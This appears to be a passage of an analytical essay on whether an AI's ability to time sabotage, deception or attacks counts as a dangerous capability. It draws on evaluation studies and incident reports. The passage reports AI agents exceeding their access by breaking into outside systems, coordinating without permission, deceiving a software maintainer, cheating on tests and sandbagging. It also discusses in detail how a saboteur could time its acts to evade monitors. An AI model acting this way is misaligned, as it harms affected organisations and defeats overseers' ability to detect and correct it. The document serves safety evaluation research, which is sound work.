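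Controlling this rate is like choosing how often to bluff, but easier, because a bluffer also has to choose the right cards, while this saboteur could choose its tasks at random. It needs some restraint and an idea of its normal error rate, but not the ability to tell good moments from bad ones.

The safeguards differ accordingly. Anthropic rates monitoring as a moderate protection against decisive sabotage but a weak one against diffuse sabotage. A model may be able to do a simple task badly without visible reasoning, which would leave monitors little to find. Against diffuse sabotage, Anthropic relies mainly on evidence that the model isn't inclined to attempt it. It also thought such sabotage was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people were still closely involved in the work. That limit depends on how the company uses the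 model, not on the model's timing.

A developer that proves a model can't choose a decisive moment has therefore ruled out only one way the model could sabotage the developer's research. The model might do comparable damage through hundreds of small failures, so an inability argument that omits this possibility is unsound even if its claim about timing is true.

### Long attacks

Security doctrine usually treats choosing a target as one stage of an attack. An attacker studies possible targets and decides which are valuable and vulnerable before preparing anything else. On this view, picking a hopeless target is a mistake in the attack itself.

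This supports the fourth premise only weakly. Defenders divide attacks into stages to find places to interrupt them. They could also interrupt an attack by cutting off the attacker's internet connection, but that doesn't make the connection part of the attacker's skill.

The order of the steps is better evidence. Five steps can come in 120 orders, and if each step depends on the one before, only one order works. An agent could perform every step perfectly when told to and still fail almost every time if it ordered them badly. Nobody would say that it knew how to carry out the attack, or that a person who did every step of a cake recipe in the wrong order knew how to bake a cake.

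Such a plan may also sometimes require doing nothing for weeks, and how long to wait may depend on how the previous step went. A tester can fix the moment and target of a single act of sabotage and then watch the agent carry it out. But most steps in a long attack have to be timed separately, so a tester who set all the times would have done much of the planning. Even detailed instructions might not be enough, because a model following a human attacker's plan would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker hadn't foreseen, as Anthropic points out.

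Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, classify these abilities differently, listing capability separately from *strategic competence*, which is the ability to anticipate how others will respond, revise plans and adapt after a setback. They make this separation only for analysis and accept that the two may overlap, so it doesn't establish that a model with poor strategy can still have the full dangerous capability. They also list access to the outside world as a separate factor, and access really is a precondition, because a company can remove it without changing the model.

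Not every attack depends on strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a single brief action can have lasting consequences. An attacker with a thousand similar targets can choose badly, fail and move on to the next one, as long as the failures don't warn the other targets. Choosing well would save time but wouldn't determine whether an attack eventually succeeded.

### The treacherous turn

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a limiting case called the *treacherous turn*. An AI system whose goals conflict with those of its developers behaves well while it is weak, because they would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. It turns against them once it is strong enough that they can't stop it. It may do nothing harmful before then, so its success depends almost entirely on when it stops cooperating.

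Choosing when to act may be less delicate than it sounds. If a system keeps growing stronger, any day after it has become strong enough will do. It needs patience and an accurate estimate of its own strength more than the ability to spot brief opportunities. An overconfident system would act too soon, and developers might replace one that waited too long.

Developers partly rely on such mistakes for warning. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it considered it very unlikely that any model up to that level would hide a bad goal by waiting for months unless earlier failures had already given people evidence of the risk. That is reasonable if timing improves gradually, because models with the same goal but worse judgement would act too early and reveal the problem, but a sudden improvement in timing could remove that warning.

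### Where timing matters

The answers in the table depend on how often an agent would succeed if it chose when to act at random. Timing is constitutive if the agent would fail too often to count as able to cause the harm. It only helps if the agent would still succeed fairly often, and it is irrelevant if the agent would succeed about as often as before. The answers assume that the agent acts alone and that a small chance of causing the harm isn't enough to count as being able to cause it.

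| Hazard | What the agent has to choose | Role of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving colleagues repeatedly while they check its work for months | What to lie about, and when to be honest | Constitutive |
| One decisive act of sabotage where important work gets close scrutiny | An important result that people won't check carefully | Constitutive |
| A long attack on one well-defended target | The order of the steps and how long to wait between them | Constitutive |
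| A treacherous turn | When it is strong enough to stop cooperating | Constitutive |
| A single lie to someone who rarely checks | A moment when this person won't check | Only helps |
| Keeping up one fixed false story for months | Very little after the story begins | Only helps |
| A long attack on any one of many similar targets, where failures don't warn the rest | Which target to try first | Only helps |
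| Many small degradations of work | How often to do it, but not when | Irrelevant |
| Searching for flaws in a private copy of a program | Nothing that affects the result, because failures have no cost | Irrelevant |

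## When the moment is supplied by someone else or does not matter

The case for treating timing as part of the capability assumes that the agent acts alone. An opponent can reply that agents often have help, and that execution is the dangerous capability because it is harder to get. In the opening case, the testers named an experiment and a time in one sentence, but falsifying the data convincingly took skill. If a person or a program can easily supply that sentence, the model's inability to do so is not very reassuring. Some harms also don't depend on a good moment or even on the right target.

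### When a person chooses

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Some security experts doubted that figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. How the group divided the work matters more here than the exact share.

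People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. Most of this was selection, and it took little time. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. Even at ten minutes for every hour of the model's work, one person could have supervised six copies.

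Once inside a network, the model itself identified the valuable systems and sorted stolen data by how useful it might be. But it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent that treats a bad password as a working one will misjudge its chance of success, but in this case people could correct it.

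"The model can do X" is therefore a different claim from "a user can do X with the model". Harding and Sharadin analyze only the first. On their account, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it tried. By analogy, a user can do X with a model if the user would reliably succeed when trying with the model's help. A model with poor timing might be unable to run an espionage campaign that an intelligence service could run with it. Conversely, a model might be able to do something that a user can't do with it, because the model refuses to help.

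How much the model helps also depends on who uses it. An intelligence service already knows which organisations matter and when a break-in is worth the risk, so a model that can only carry out the break-in may give it most of what it lacks. A novice may choose targets and timing as badly as the model does, and would probably still fail if one failure would rule out another attempt. A model that also gave good advice about timing would help the novice much more than the intelligence service.

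Defenders of the constitutive claim can reply that the campaign did depend on good selection, but people supplied it, so the ability to carry out the campaign belonged to the people and the model together. This is fair, but it makes the claim much less useful to a developer worried about misuse. Suppose an employee wants the unsafe model in the opening case released and knows which experiments nobody is repeating. The employee can tell the agent, which has succeeded every time someone else picked the moment.

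But people can't always decide for a model when it should act. The operators of the espionage campaign made a few decisions between long stretches of work. A deception that requires a fresh choice in every conversation would need someone to supervise it almost constantly, and some opportunities pass before a person could respond.

### When another program chooses

A program can make some of these choices instead. The espionage group had built software that tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next, handling some of the sequencing that a long attack needs.

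Another AI agent can also supply the moment to act. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline on a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

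Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that one agent had become a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. The coordination was far from perfect, and OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored requests to pause.

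Agents running a single internal model carried out most of the break-in, so some of them were probably taking instructions from copies of themselves. If a model can choose good moments for its copies to act, it is odd to say that it lacks that ability. Testers should try pairing an agent with a copy of itself that only plans. If the pair succeeds, the model had an ability that the first test failed to elicit.

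A method published in September 2026 helps to show how much a planner would add. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested models on tasks involving images and video. A model that puts pictures in the wrong order may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may only have misjudged where the camera was. To find out which, they split each task into smaller ones, identified which of these were prerequisites for others, and compared three scores:

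- *Natural capability* is how often the model succeeds without help.
- *Intrinsic capability* is how often it succeeds when testers give it the correct answers to the prerequisites.
- *Resilience capability* is how often it succeeds when testers give it wrong answers to them.

The measure is causal because the testers set the prerequisites themselves instead of observing which errors occur together. If intrinsic capability is much higher than natural capability, the model mainly fails at an earlier step. If the two are close and both are low, the model probably lacks the skill the final step needs.

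Across 12 models, supplying correct prerequisites raised the average score on tasks that Hu and colleagues class as cognitive from 0.41 to 0.72. Models that had seemed bad at reasoning were often reasoning from a misperception. But on spatial and temporal tasks, about three-quarters of the errors remained. In one task, a single correct prerequisite raised the score from 0.27 to 0.65.

The sabotage agent has equivalent scores. In the earlier example where it mistook a fifth of poor occasions for good ones, its natural capability was about 37%, its intrinsic capability 90% and its resilience capability 10%. Hu and colleagues also calculate how much of a model's failure disappears when testers supply one prerequisite:

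(success with the prerequisite − success without help) / (1 − success without help)

For the agent, this is (0.90 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.84. Supplying the occasion would remove 84% of its failures.

That result seems to favour the view that the agent has the capability and uses it badly, but only if timing is listed as a prerequisite. An evaluator could equally make "choose a good occasion" a task in its own right, and the agent would then do badly at it with no earlier step to explain the failure. The method can show which step failed, but not whether that step is part of the dangerous capability.

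It can, however, help to predict what would happen if someone added a planner. Let I be the agent's intrinsic capability, R its resilience capability and q the share of the planner's chosen occasions that are good. If the agent always follows the planner, then:

chance of success = qI + (1 − q)R

A planner that chooses a good moment four times in five would raise the agent's chance of success to 74%, twice its chance alone. A planner that chooses a good moment only a third of the time would add nothing, because the agent already does that well alone.

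Nobody appears to have used this method to test for sabotage, where it would have limits. Testers who control a replica of a company know which experiments people are checking, so they can supply a good moment to act. But in a year-long deception, the right moment for the next step depends on what has already happened, so testers would have to supply a new one after almost every step.

As with misuse, a defender of the constitutive claim can correctly say that the agent and its planner form a new system that is good at choosing when to act. But anyone with access to the agent may be able to build such a system, so a developer needs to know how well the agent does when someone else tells it when to act, as well as how well it does alone.

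### When nobody chooses well

Accidents are harder for the constitutive claim to accommodate, because they can do serious harm even when nobody selects well.

In the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, agents had to exploit weaknesses in software. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from this group. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had already found the answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had found them, and hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how to fool it. OpenAI says that the scoring system made no such check, so this effort did not improve their scores.

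The plan was badly chosen because it couldn't achieve its aim and didn't stay secret. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later. By then the agents had obtained some private data and gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, calling the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" and describing the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. In August, OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

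The incident also casts doubt on the premise that one failed attempt prevents others. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The company rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. People had noticed the agents' activity more than once, but those handling the outage didn't realise what it meant, so the agents could try again.

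After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven affected runs. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. In every case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

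| Model | How it reached a real organisation | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It took a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It publicly released harmful software meant for a fictional company, and 15 outside systems ran it | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Its assigned target shut down, and it took nearby systems for part of the exercise | It recognised a real company and stopped |
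| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its assigned target, tried and failed to end the task, and looked elsewhere | It ran out of its computing allowance |

One of the organisations that Mythos 5 affected was a security company whose scanner ran the software automatically. The model then used the company's credentials to get into its database. According to Anthropic, the model didn't know the company existed when it released the software, so it can't have chosen the company as a target.

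Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had reason to think that everything was simulated. By September, it had instead concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. The internal research model's decision to stop may also have been luck. When Anthropic reran that part of the transcript, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

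These incidents show that a model can do serious harm while badly misjudging what it should attack, but not that it could carry out a harm that depends on choosing well. If the harm is a break-in at some outside organisation, being able to carry out the attack is enough, so knowing when to act is not part of the dangerous capability. The incidents are weak evidence that a model could make a particular company believe a false safety result, because none of these models had to keep a company deceived.

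The models also had some skill at selection, since they could not have got as far as they did without choosing many intermediate steps well enough for the next to work. Their worst mistakes were about which systems they were allowed to attack and, at OpenAI, what the attack would achieve.

Poor selection protects a company if it leads a saboteur to act when people are watching, but it causes accidents if it leads a model to attack the wrong organisation, so a developer can't treat it as a safety feature in general. Training a model to distinguish real systems from simulated ones might prevent accidents, but it could also help a saboteur behave well in tests and wait until it is in real use to act.

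Being able to tell real systems from simulated ones might not be enough to prevent accidents. In Anthropic's reruns, hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to say they were real, but not much less likely to continue. It reliably abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

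Another incident involved a harm that depended on winning someone's trust. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

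The agent's technical skill wasn't enough here, because a maintainer also had to believe the agent. It might have succeeded with a more trusting person or at a busier moment, though nobody tested this. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. One refusal is therefore poor evidence that the agent could not deceive a maintainer.

### Whose capability it is

With the invented figures, the same agent succeeds 37% of the time alone, 74% with a fairly good planner and 90% with a user who always knows when nobody is checking. The figures differ because they describe the capabilities of a model, a system and a user, respectively. When a harm requires a good moment, a model acting alone has to choose that moment as well as carry out the action, but it may only need to carry out the action if a user or planner chooses the moment.

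Whether a developer should assess what a model can do alone or with help choosing when to act depends on who can use the model and for what. If the model is sold to the public, knowing what it can do alone tells a developer little about misuse, because many users can choose their own targets and moments. If the model is an agent working inside the company that built it, its own timing matters more, but a dishonest employee or another agent could still make up for its weaknesses.

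The surrounding system can also make a model safer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That difference reflects the models' tendencies rather than their abilities, and it might disappear if someone ran them in another system.

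A developer who makes an inability argument based on timing therefore has to specify whose inability it covers. If it covers only a model acting alone, the developer must also show that the model will continue to act alone. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, but they found one another.

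## Whether poor timing is better described as propensity

An agent working alone may pick bad moments even though it could pick good ones. On one view, this is usually why a model's timing is poor, because when a model uses a skill reflects its tendencies. A surgeon who operates on people who would have recovered anyway may be highly skilled but too quick to operate. If the sabotage agent is like that surgeon, its failures show what it tends to do, and a developer can't infer from them that it is unable to do better.

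This view fits how researchers classify tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 propensities, two of which would directly affect timing. *Risk aversion* is a preference for safe options over gambles, and *temporal discounting* is how quickly a reward loses value with delay. An agent that discounted heavily might falsify the first experiment it came across even though it knew a better chance was coming next week.

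### When more can be worse

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the difference between capabilities and propensities a mathematical form. It starts from a standard formula for capability, which psychologists developed for testing people:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The function σ turns that gap into a probability of success, which is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as ability grows, so more ability never makes success less likely.

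A propensity can hurt in both directions, so each task has a lower limit, b_l, and an upper limit, b_u, and θ now stands for the strength of the tendency:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

The first σ is small when the system has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. The constant A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the interval. The final version also makes the slope steeper for narrow intervals by replacing a with a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the interval's width.

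One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. The interval for this question runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. If the parameter a is 1, a system at −1 always picks the best option. A system at 0 picks it about 90% of the time, and one at the upper limit of 1 about 54% of the time. A system at 3 picks it only about 4% of the time because it is so cautious that it nearly always takes the certain $10. A system at −5 also succeeds about 4% of the time, but it fails by choosing the chance of $500. Either system could fail in this way even if it had calculated the averages correctly.

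If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and only the formula for capability remains, so mathematically a capability is a propensity that a system can't have too much of.

Propensities are also easy to change. The researchers prompted 12 models to show different levels of risk aversion, from an absolute preference for risk to an absolute preference for safety, and did the same for three other propensities. For risk aversion, the requested and measured levels had a correlation of at least 0.90 in 11 of the 12 models. Prompting had less effect on some other combinations of model and propensity. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o only partly followed instructions to be more introverted or extraverted.

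They then checked whether propensities help predict what a model will get right, using 360 questions that each came with a passage of text. Half of the questions had no answer in the passage, and the model was supposed to say so. Doing well takes the ability to tell whether the passage contains the answer and a tendency to be neither too eager nor too hesitant to answer. An agent needs a very similar ability and tendency when it decides whether to act.

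The researchers rated what each question demanded and trained a program to predict each model's successes. They scored the program by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. With ratings for 18 capabilities, it averaged about 0.68. Adding a rating for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised this to about 0.69. On six existing benchmarks, adding ratings for three propensities made no significant difference when the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, but raised the score by 0.019 when it was tested on a benchmark left out of its training.

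These gains are small, even on questions the researchers chose because over-answering should matter. Still, they show that a list of capabilities leaves something out. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks, but they have not tested this.

### What shape selection has

Selecting when to act involves both capability and propensity. The earlier agent accepts 90% of good occasions and 20% of poor ones, and one occasion in ten is good. Suppose its impressions follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, and only its readiness to act changes. In the last column, the agent has a 5% chance of losing its access after each occasion it passes up.

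| Poor occasions accepted | Good occasions accepted | Chance of success if it can wait forever | Chance of success if it may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 18% |
| 20% | 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 3% | 60% | 65% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 86% | 23% |

When the agent may lose access, it can be too eager or too cautious, so its success rises and then falls as its caution increases, as expected of a propensity. When it can wait forever, more caution always helps, which is the pattern expected of a capability, even though caution is still only a tendency. Because the shape of the curve depends partly on the situation, an evaluator can't classify a trait just by checking whether more of it is always better.

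Discrimination, by contrast, behaves like a capability in both columns if the agent sets a sensible threshold. Even if the agent might lose access, perfect judgement would raise its success rate to 62%, as in the earlier example.

This lets us divide the agent's shortfall into two parts. When the agent may lose access, it succeeds 32% of the time at its usual threshold and about 43% at the best threshold, and that gap is due to propensity. The gap between 43% and 62% is due to poor discrimination, and no change in caution would close it. A developer making an inability argument should use the 43% figure, because caution is easy to change.

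Measuring the two parts in a real model would be harder than this. The questions in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* are deliberately easy so that wrong answers reflect a tendency. An agent, however, could misjudge a chance for sabotage for many reasons. The scales are also rough. Romero and colleagues had one model write more than 8,000 questions with intended intervals and another judge the intervals independently. The models agreed exactly on only 30.5% of the questions, though both limits of their intervals were within one level on 83.2%.

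### Learning when to use what one knows

If poor timing were mostly a tendency, a little training might fix it in a model that already has the other skills. The closest evidence comes from mathematics. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) studies nine "thinking" models, which developers have trained to reason at length before answering, and the base models they came from.

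The researchers first used software to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that made it take that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution. Wherever the two models predicted different next fragments of text, the thinking model's internal activity determined which adjustment to apply. Roughly speaking, the base model carried out the reasoning steps at times set by the thinking model.

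For the four thinking models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy between the base and thinking models. In the largest pair, the base model solved 69.5% of a set of school-level problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%.

Recovery was much lower for four models trained by *distillation*, which means imitating solutions written by another model. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for these, although the individual results they list average closer to 8%. A ninth model, trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, recovered about 20%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches it new steps.

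A further experiment applied the adjustments at random points in the text. Recovery had been about 77% in the two pairs tested. With random timing, it fell to 28% in the larger pair, and the smaller hybrid did worse than its base model alone.

The experiment shows that the base models lacked little except a sense of timing, but it doesn't establish that this sense takes little training to acquire. The hybrids trained by reinforcement learning needed adjustments to only about 5 to 12% of the text, but a fully trained thinking model running alongside decided when to make each adjustment.

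Choosing when to act among opponents may also be harder to learn than solving mathematics problems. A model can find a slip in a calculation by rereading its own writing, but a saboteur may most need to know what a colleague plans to do tomorrow, which may not be recorded in any file. Colleagues who grow suspicious check more often, whereas a mathematics problem doesn't change when someone tries to solve it. Reinforcement learning in mathematics also allows thousands of failures, while a single failure may end a saboteur's access.

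A developer's closed replica would remove the last difficulty, because an agent could fail there as often as the testers liked. Ordinary training might also remove it, if it rewarded agents for waiting for the right moment in negotiations or security exercises. A developer that wants to use an agent's poor timing as evidence should therefore find out how much training it would take to improve that timing.

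### Harmful only in some situations

A model can also miss good opportunities to cause harm because its harmful tendency isn't active when they come up. Anthropic distinguishes *coherent* misalignment, in which a model acts as one consistent agent with bad aims, from *context-dependent* misalignment, in which it behaves more like several characters. At least one of those characters is misaligned, and the situation determines which one appears.

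In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were ordinary and 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful answers to general questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

The same happened with computer code. In one experiment, 90% of the training examples were code with security flaws and the rest were harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were harmful, but 25% were when it was instructed to format its answers as code. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the effect.

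A model might sabotage its work in response to a trigger, such as fish or the format of an answer, that is unrelated to whether someone is likely to notice the harm. It might then sabotage a trivial script and do honest work on the experiment that decides whether a product is safe. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would be about equal, so an evaluator would measure no discrimination. Yet the model might be an excellent judge of opportunities, and might carefully conceal the sabotage whenever the trigger appeared.

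Anthropic draws a similar conclusion about its own models. Much of the harm from sabotaging research may come from a few rare opportunities, and a narrow trigger may miss all of them. Anthropic expects the trigger and these opportunities to coincide rarely, but thinks they could, for example if a company started using the model with a new format for its most important experiments.

A narrow trigger is also harder to find. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put flaws into code only under particular conditions of use. Its alignment audit did not detect this, although its monitoring does catch the behaviour itself. Poor timing of this kind therefore only weakly supports an inability argument, because it depends on a coincidence that the developer doesn't know about and might accidentally end.

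### Telling the explanations apart

An agent may choose occasions poorly because of *inability* (it can't tell good occasions from bad ones), *disuse* (it could, but doesn't look or doesn't act on what it knows) or *reluctance* (it recognises a good occasion and holds back). Four tests would help to separate these causes, although nobody appears to have run all four on sabotage.

Testers describe several occasions for acting in a replica whose schedules they control, and ask the agent to rank them without acting. They then compare this ranking with the occasions the agent chooses when it does act. If it ranks well but chooses badly, it can tell good occasions from bad ones, and its poor choices have some other cause.

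Models do show such gaps. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models repeatedly choose between buttons that paid out different amounts at random. The models reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time. Even when they did, 64% of their actions were *greedy*: they pressed whichever button had paid best so far instead of trying others. These models are small and old, but *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a newer one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to fetch a key and get through a locked door. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway.

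Okcu and colleagues also found that reasoning brought the model's actions closer to those favoured by its estimated beliefs and preferences, but made its estimated beliefs about where it was less precise. An agent may therefore choose better without knowing more. The researchers warn that their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure.

Real occasions come one at a time, so testers should also present them in sequence.

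Testers could reward an agent for good timing in a harmless task. For example, it might have to install updates on shared computers while nobody is using them, and lose its access if it interrupts someone. Like a saboteur, it would need to read schedules and anticipate what colleagues will do. If it did well here but timed sabotage badly, it would have most of the ability to time sabotage well, and something else would be holding it back. If it failed at both, it might be unable to choose good times, or it might never think to check, so testers should repeat the task with a reminder to check.

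Testers can tell an agent when the moment is good. If it still doesn't act, it is either reluctant or bad at execution. The sabotage agent has already passed this test, so it is willing and executes well, but the test doesn't show whether its timing is poor because it can't judge the moment or because it doesn't use that ability.

Willingness has to be measured separately because skill is not a reliable guide to it. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which puts models in simulated criminal scenarios, found that two of Anthropic's models carried out individual steps almost equally well but differed widely in their tendency to do excessive harm. Interviewing the models afterwards could not replace measuring their behaviour, since both often refused to cooperate when the questions were worded more strongly. In *PropensityBench*, models often avoided risky behaviour only when the harm was explicit, so testers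 could describe the same occasion with and without an obvious warning and see whether the agent's choice changes.

Training the agent briefly on selection can help show whether its poor timing is a matter of propensity or ability. If a handful of examples produces a large improvement, the agent probably had most of the ability already, whereas if it takes thousands, the training probably taught it something new. There is no sharp line between these cases, but for an inability argument, the amount of training matters more than which label applies, because it indicates how much effort it would take to give the model good timing. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between what their models knew and what they did.

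| Test | Inability | Disuse | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank occasions without acting | Ranks badly | Ranks well | Ranks well, unless it refuses |
| Choose moments in a harmless task | Chooses badly | Chooses well once reminded | Chooses well |
| Act at a moment the testers supply | Succeeds | Succeeds | Holds back |
| Brief training on selection | Improves slowly | Improves quickly | Improves quickly, if the training makes it willing |

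An agent that is merely hasty could tell better moments to act from worse ones but would act too soon. Testers could identify it by telling it to act only when very confident, which should help it much more than an agent that can't tell these moments apart.

### How sandbagging could spoil the tests

A model that deliberately underperforms could produce every result in the column for inability. It would rank occasions poorly, choose poorly in the harmless task if it guessed the purpose, and succeed whenever the testers told it when to act. Training is the only thing that might reveal that it was underperforming on purpose.

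*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) shows how hard it is to detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team judged only one of the five models correctly when it read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, and two when it could also train the models.

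Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to the test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because a model that needs only one example to choose well is dangerous whether or not it was pretending.

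Training on examples from other tests did not work, so training on the harmless task may not work either. A model could learn to choose well when installing updates but still choose badly when the task is sabotage. Testers would have to train on the dangerous choice itself, inside the replica.

The tests in this experiment also had clear right answers, and the models had been trained to sandbag. One example may not be enough when the best moment is debatable, or when a model underperforms for its own reasons. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models trained to underperform strategically could resist reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities. Reinforcement learning can reward a good choice only if the model sometimes makes it, so testers should also include demonstrations of good choices.

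Anthropic says it can't rule out sandbagging in its tests of covert ability, partly because it did no training on the specific tasks. Its main evidence against sandbagging is that scores on some of these tests have risen plausibly from one model to the next, a pattern it doubts Mythos Preview could fake. But in a separate test, the model once deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. Anthropic also warns that crude training on secret-keeping could produce abilities the model wouldn't otherwise have, so while a low score before training may understate the danger, a high score afterward may overstate it.

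### A third category

Selection might be neither a capability nor a propensity. Sienicki and Sienicki list strategic competence separately from both capability and misalignment, so on their account it is not a matter of what a system is inclined to do. They point out that solving a technical problem is different from acting where others can respond.

Singling out timing is useful in practice because a company could run thorough capability and propensity tests and still learn almost nothing about its model's timing. Capability tests often fix in advance when the model acts. Propensity tests such as *PropensityBench* record whether a model chooses something dangerous, but not whether it chose a moment when the attempt would have worked.

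But each part of selection is either a capability or a propensity, so a third category would have nothing in it. A model can try and fail to anticipate colleagues, revise a plan or recognise an opportunity, so these are capabilities under Harding and Sharadin's definition. Impatience, caution and a trigger such as the word "fish" are propensities. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no scale for strategic competence and no rule for combining it with the other factors.

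A third label could also do some harm. The European code of practice bases risk tiers on capabilities, so a company that put strategising in its own category might feel free to leave it out. Psychologists already have a word, "competency", that covers parts of both capability and propensity, but Romero and colleagues avoid it because people outside psychology easily confuse it with capability.

It would be better to keep strategic competence among the capabilities and give it its own score. For the agent that may lose its access, a developer would report a 32% chance of success at the agent's usual level of caution, a 43% chance at the best level, and how easily a prompt moves the agent from one level to the other.

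## What tests of AI models have shown about timing

In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could recognise a good opportunity to act in secret. Its risk update focused on three abilities the model would need to commit sabotage covertly and on the first try: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, keeping a secret, and what Anthropic called "careful and decisive action". The last means acting at the right moment and holding back when an attempt would fail and perhaps expose the model.

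### Asking a model to act only when confident

Anthropic had no test designed to measure whether a model knows when to act, so it adapted two sets of tasks it already used. In both, a model works on an ordinary task while trying to complete a hidden one without being noticed. In the adapted versions, Anthropic told the model to be careful and to attempt the hidden task only if it was confident of success.

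On one set, SHADE-Arena, the model given the most successful wording of this instruction attempted only one task and succeeded at it about 35% of the time, which Anthropic describes as significantly higher than usual. As a rough comparison, the model completed the hidden task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length in the ordinary version of the test.

The same wording also led to fewer attempts on the other set, Minimal-LinuxBench, but a smaller share of them succeeded. Anthropic suggests that either the SHADE-Arena result was a coincidence or the model can judge its chances of success more easily there.

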